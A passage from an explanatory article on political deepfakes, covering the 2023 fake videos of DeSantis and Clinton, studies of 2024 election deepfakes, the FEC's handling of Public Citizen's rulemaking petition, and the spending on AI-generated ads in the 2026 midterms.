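On 1 September, the makers of the Clinton video released a two-minute clip in which DeSantis, at a desk, says he is dropping out and blames his poor debate performance and Trump's return to X. C3PMeme posted it with the caption "What Ron DeSantis should say but won't… #deepfake" and named @Ramble_Rants and a third meme maker as collaborators. Tuquero traced the footage to a virtual press conference DeSantis held with New England reporters on 15 August.

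Forensics experts examined this fake more closely than the Clinton video. Farid concluded that it combined an AI-generated voice with existing footage, in which a model had redrawn the mouth and lower jaw to fit the new words. The sound and picture were still out of sync in several places. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo thought that the voice came from text-to-speech software, and noticed that it had no breathing sounds. The teeth were often blurry and changed from frame to frame. Farid and Lyu both called such a video "fairly easy" to make. Walter Scheirer of Notre Dame, another media forensics expert, told Check Your Fact (*Video To Show Ron DeSantis Dropping Out Of The 2024 Republican Primary*, 2023) that the audio sounded unnatural at different points.

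A viewer who missed these flaws had little reason to doubt the video. DeSantis was far behind in the polls, the events cited in the video had happened, and candidates do withdraw after bad debates. The closest thing to a clue was his praise for Trump as "the greatest president of my lifetime". Viewers who missed the flaws therefore needed a label to tell them the video was fake. All three collaborators posted it at about the same time, but only C3PMeme's post called it a deepfake. Together the three posts had a little over 100,000 views.

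The same day, an account named Steven Savage posted the video as "BREAKING NEWS". That copy passed 700,000 views, roughly seven times the makers' combined total, whereas the original Clinton video had drawn more views than its best-known repost. Savage wrote a day later that the clip was "obviously a #DeepFake meme", but he did so in a separate post. More unlabelled copies appeared on TikTok. DeSantis's spokesman denied that the video was real. Twitter users again wrote corrections, one of them at about 15:18 UTC on 2 September, judging by its ID in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). People were still posting the clip on 12 September, when a new copy drew a note within about 20 minutes, judging by the times in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023).

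Farid thought it "fairly clear" that the makers had not set out to deceive, because the YouTube version carried a plain label, but he warned that the label could be lost as the video spread elsewhere. His view is a fair reading of C3PMeme's posts, but less so of those by the two collaborators who left the label off. DeSantis did later suspend his campaign, on 21 January 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Video of Ron DeSantis Dropping Out of 2024 Presidential Race Circulating*.

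### What survives copying

| Fake (2023) | Posted or shared by | Signs for the viewer | In copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assigned candidate", 30 March | @Ramble_Rants | Absurd confession, "Hail Hydra", closing graphic | TikTok copy lost the graphic |
| Clinton endorsement, 11 April | @Ramble_Rants, with C3PMeme | "Hail Hydra", handle under the logo, admission in a reply | Reposts lost the reply |
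| Spaces parody, 24 May | Trump, from a Rumble account | Absurd throughout | Joke survives |
| Gates endorsement, by 2 June | Unknown | None reported beyond the mismatched lips | Nothing to lose |
| Trump and Fauci, 5 June | DeSantis War Room | Visual flaws only | Nothing to lose |
| DeSantis withdrawal, 1 September | C3PMeme and two collaborators | "#deepfake" in one caption, makers' names in the picture | Reposts lost the caption |

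Absurd content is part of the recording, so it is copied along with it. It protects viewers best when it fills the whole clip, as in the Spaces parody, where any ten seconds would reveal the joke. In the Clinton video, the only absurd content is two words at the very end, which a trimmed copy would lose and an impatient viewer would miss. C3PMeme had reason to know that viewers might miss them, having said on a podcast that "people's attention spans are zero", as quoted in New Times Broward-Palm Beach.

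A label in the caption is much clearer, because "#deepfake" requires no knowledge of comics. It protects the maker's own followers, who probably need it least. But it disappears when someone downloads the video and uploads it again, because it is attached only to the original post.

A mark inside the picture survives unless somebody crops or covers it. The withdrawal video had one, which Kristensen (2023) transcribed in *Florida governor Ron DeSantis has not dropped out* as "LEAHMEMES, C3PMEME, RAMBLE RANTS". It contained the makers' names but no warning that the video was fake, so it helped only suspicious viewers who looked the names up. The handle in the Clinton video was even less useful as a warning because it looked like part of MSNBC's branding.

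New Times Broward-Palm Beach also wrote that the Clinton video contained a disclaimer saying it was fake and "made for giggles". The fact-checks of the Twitter copies mention no such disclaimer, and C3PMeme probably would not have offered "Hail Hydra" to the Daily Dot as a suitable disclaimer if the clip had carried a written one. The newspaper may have seen a version on C3PMeme's website or YouTube channel. If so, people who saw the video on Twitter would not have seen the disclaimer.

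None of the reports describes any of these fakes as having the words "AI-generated" on the screen. An April advertisement from the Republican National Committee imagined disasters under a re-elected Biden and, according to Semafor, labelled its images as AI in the clip itself. Someone would have had to crop that label out deliberately, whereas C3PMeme's hashtag disappeared when Savage wrote a new caption.

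## The video as a warning about elections, and what followed

### How a joke became a standard example

On 30 May 2023, seven weeks after the video came out, Reuters used it to open a long report on AI and the coming election. The version in the Inquirer describes the race as one "where reality is up for grabs". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, one of about two dozen specialists Reuters interviewed, feared fakes that "drop right before the election that nobody has a chance to take down".

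Reuters identified the clip as a deepfake by the fourth paragraph, so it did not present the endorsement as real. But it left out "Hail Hydra" and the makers' admission, although Reuters fact-checkers had covered the video at least a week earlier. Without those details, a partisan joke looks like an anonymous forgery. The report also cited an estimate by DeepMedia, the detection company, that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media in 2023. That figure covers deepfakes of every kind worldwide, so readers can learn little from it about elections.

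André Spicer, a professor of organisational behaviour in London, went further in a Guardian essay of January 2024, which the Taipei Times reprinted. He opened by saying that "the shape of politics to come" had appeared in a video. He quoted Clinton's first few sentences and wrote that "further investigations" had found the clip to be AI-generated, which is a strange description because the maker had admitted it in a reply the same morning. Spicer did not mention that admission or the video's ending either.

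The video is also a poor example of Spicer's subject. He and two colleagues use "botshit" to mean false statements that chatbots produce by guessing and people then repeat uncritically. Nothing suggests that a chatbot wrote the Clinton script, and the video's makers knew the endorsement was false. The video is closer to bullshit in the older sense that Spicer borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which is speech meant to persuade without regard to the truth.

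The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI and classifies it with AI-written explanations. One entry, *Botshit deepfake video of Hillary Clinton sparks AI misinformation concerns*, relies on a Hungarian article about botshit from 8 January 2024. The entry classes the matter as an "AI incident" with realised harm because AI outputs "have already caused such harms". However, it does not identify any deceived voter or other damage, and its evidence is an anecdote from an opinion essay. Its own summary calls for action "before such deepfakes distort political realities", which puts the harm in the future. The entry also groups the botshit article with one about job cuts at the language-learning company Duolingo and another about the risk of human extinction. The OECD attaches a disclaimer that such information does not represent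 its official views.

The AI Incident Database does not seem to list the Clinton video. This is not evidence that the video was harmless, since the database depends on what people submit. Its page on Ron DeSantis lists C3PMeme as the source of the withdrawal video, and another entry covers deepfakes from Trump's campaign. It also includes a July 2023 attack ad in which Never Back Down, a political committee supporting DeSantis, used an AI version of Trump's voice. The Clinton video would qualify for the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker and colleagues introduced, but it is unclear whether that database includes it.

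### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

By December 2024, researchers could compare the warnings with a year of real elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the 78 cases that WIRED had collected from elections around the world. They judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. These included parodies, chatbot errors and cases where campaigns used AI openly, such as a Californian candidate with laryngitis who spoke to voters through a clone of his voice.

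For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, using voice actors, video editors or Photoshop experts. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited the News Literacy Project, which found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content among the falsehoods it documented about the US election. One cheapfake that year slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, so that she seemed to slur her words.

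The cost argument is convincing for campaigns but less so for hobbyists. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The difference between $1 and $300 matters little to a campaign, but few people would pay $300 for every joke they post on Twitter. An impressionist could have voiced the Clinton script, but two pseudonymous meme makers probably would not have hired one.

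Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on the demand for misinformation. People look for information that fits their worldview and are less sceptical when they find it, so a crude fake can succeed with those who already agree, but even a sophisticated one will rarely convert anyone else. Additional fakes then compete for the attention of the same partisans. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier endorsed this analysis and added that people share such things as "a form of social signaling". This fits many of the replies to the Clinton video, which seemed to come from people glad of another reason to distrust DeSantis.

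This theory is harder to apply to a party primary, however. DeSantis's supporters did not want to hear that he was a puppet, but most of them probably distrusted Clinton as much as Trump's supporters did. The fake used that shared distrust to attack a candidate only one camp disliked. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that their account may apply best to close, polarised races between parties with similar reach.

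A later study, *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025), drew on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. It sorted a sample of 70 deepfakes from the 2024 presidential race by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject.

| | Attacks its subject | Flatters its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 11.6% ("darkfakes") | 10.1% ("glowfakes") |
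| Unrealistic | 34.8% ("foefakes") | 43.5% ("fanfakes") |

The percentages match 8, 7, 24 and 30 cases out of 69, so one of the 70 was apparently left unclassified. About eight cases were therefore realistic attacks, the kind of deepfake most people worry about. Their creators were no more likely to use new AI tools than traditional editing.

The Clinton video does not fit neatly into any of the four categories. The voice and the MSNBC frame are realistic, but the salute is absurd. The video has Clinton praise DeSantis in order to damage him. The clip is a foefake to viewers who understand the ending, but it works as a darkfake under a caption reading "BREAKING". Any count of deceptive deepfakes therefore depends on whether researchers classify the original or the reposts.

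Both studies are good evidence against the prediction that deceptive deepfakes would flood the 2024 election, but they cannot show that the ones in circulation had no effect. They count only fakes that somebody noticed and recorded, and eight realistic attacks could in principle reach more people than sixty jokes. Neither study measures what voters believed or how they voted.

The case for alarm relies less on numbers. Daniel Schiff, who helped build the political deepfakes database, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had "seemingly quite effectively" stirred partisan animus and helped cement misleading views of candidates. AI had not, however, driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford argued that Americans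 are losing faith in institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a related danger, the "liar's dividend", in which powerful people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

These concerns are reasonable, but the Clinton video is weak evidence for any of them. It appeared nine months before the first primary contest, so it did not test West's fear of a last-minute fake, and nobody measured its effect on voters.

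### Why the requested federal rule would have missed it

Public Citizen, the advocacy group that objected to the DeSantis campaign's fake pictures of Trump and Fauci, tried to get federal rules in place before the election. In May 2023 it filed a *Petition for Rulemaking* with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. A section of that law on "fraudulent misrepresentation", 52 U.S.C. § 30124, bars candidates and their employees or agents from posing as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Public Citizen asked the commission to confirm that this ban covers a candidate who releases a deepfake of an opponent.

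On 22 June the commissioners split 3–3, so they took no action. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* quoted Commissioner Allen Dickerson as saying the commission could police only people who pretend to be another candidate's agent or who raise money under a false identity. The chairwoman, Dara Lindenbaum, also doubted that the commission had jurisdiction but voted to invite comments, hoping they would help Congress.

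Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July, this time exempting communications with a clear and conspicuous disclosure that AI had generated the content. In August the commission voted unanimously to take comments. *Comments sought on amending regulation to include deliberately deceptive Artificial Intelligence* (Garr, 2023) gave the deadline as 16 October. The commission received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the election, it closed the matter by a bipartisan vote without starting a rulemaking. In an interpretive rule the same month, it stated that the existing section applies whatever technology a person uses.

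The dispute was over what it means to speak "for" someone. Public Citizen argued that a candidate who makes a video of an opponent saying something false is fraudulently speaking for that opponent. The chairman disagreed in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, arguing that the section forbids lying about who is behind a message but not about what an opponent said. As an example of the first, he cited a Republican campaign in California that attacked its Democratic opponent in 2000 in a letter under the heading of the county's Democrats. In his view, invented quotations are closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

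Even if Public Citizen had won that argument, its rule would probably not have covered the Clinton video. The section's main prohibition applies only to candidates and their employees or agents. No evidence shows that @Ramble_Rants or C3PMeme was working for Trump's campaign in April 2023, and the Dilley Meme Team's later ties to the campaign would not prove an agency relationship then. Public Citizen conceded in its comments that a rule would have "limited reach" and would not address abuses by outside groups.

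Clinton's own position is another obstacle, because she was not a candidate in 2023 and the video did not present her as a spokeswoman for the Democratic Party. A lawyer could argue that the false endorsement misrepresented DeSantis, but he doesn't speak in the clip and had not yet announced his candidacy. The rule might therefore not have covered the video even if Trump's campaign had made it. A second prohibition in § 30124 applies to anyone who pretends to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money, but the clip contains no request for money.

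The pictures of Trump and Fauci fit the request much better, because one candidate's campaign had published them to damage another candidate. Congress would have had to pass a new law to cover independent meme makers. Cooksey cited several bills as proof that the commission did not already have the power. One of them, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would have applied to anyone who knowingly distributed deceptive AI media to influence an election.

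### From memes to paid advertising in 2026

Cooksey also argued that campaigns had made little use of AI and that the concerns remained "for the most part, theoretical". That was a fair description of paid advertising in the 2024 election, for which the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads. For the 2026 midterms, the total was thousands of times higher.

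The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave its first count of spending on AI-generated political ads, which was at least $19.7 million by late May. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated the count in September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported the October figures in Fortune. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) relayed a still higher total from Poynter.

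| Count | AI ads identified | Spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | Rogelberg |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | Deck |

Deck does not name the source of the last figure. It is probably Wesleyan again, because he says the total is more than 3,000 times that of 2024, and $187 million is about 3,700 times $50,000.

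The researchers found the ads through news coverage, AI disclaimers and their own coders, and took spending estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact. They warn that they must have missed many ads. The count includes any ad made partly with AI, even if AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so the $137 million includes spending on ads that were not deepfakes. It was also a modest share of all election advertising. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the party totals in Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

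Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending in the October count. More than 70% of the ads had no AI disclaimer. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times on how AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. In 2023 the meme makers had used her in the same way against DeSantis, a fellow Republican.

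Campaigns had been more cautious in 2024. A Center for Democracy and Technology study, cited in Tuquero's *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026), found that political actors feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer, an analyst at the center, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had become "a really normalizing force". Wack and colleagues note that the White House shared pictures of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman. In September 2025 Trump posted a fake video promoting imaginary miracle hospital beds (OECD, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Trump Spreads MedBed Conspiracy Theory*, 2025). Two months later the New York Times ran an article headlined "Trump Elevates Once-Fringe Meme Makers to the Mainstream".

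Several AI ads targeting James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, make a useful comparison with the Clinton video. In June 2026 the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity published six of them within days. In one, a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings, to the tune of "My Favorite Things", about children changing gender. In another, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". By 22 June the ads had appeared on Facebook about 1.4 million times.

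The sponsor published these ads under its own name, so nobody had to trace them to a pseudonymous account. Unlike the Clinton clip, they are absurd from beginning to end, but they are still inaccurate. The song implies that Talarico wants to change the gender of "all your offspring", although he had said that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for armed men. He had called for a giant welcome mat and "a lock on the door", but the ad leaves out the lock. A viewer can know that such a scene is invented and still come away with a false idea of the candidate's position, a possibility that Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, raised with Rogelberg.

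The National Republican Senatorial Committee used a different method in March, when it showed an AI-generated Talarico reading posts he had really written. Searching for other records of the words gave reason to doubt the Clinton video, but the same search would confirm that Talarico's words were his, although he never made the recording.

*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) noted that the effect of such ads on voters was still unknown shortly before the election. State laws had multiplied by then. The Express Tribune (2026) counted 28 states with rules on AI in political ads, most of which require disclosure rather than ban the ads. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election.

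Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, posted an AI ad of his own in which Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender. The post's ID number dates it to 8 September, eight weeks before election day and well outside the Texas window. Paxton was a federal candidate, and Public Citizen had asked the FEC to forbid such candidates from using AI to attribute false words to their opponents unless the ad clearly disclosed this.
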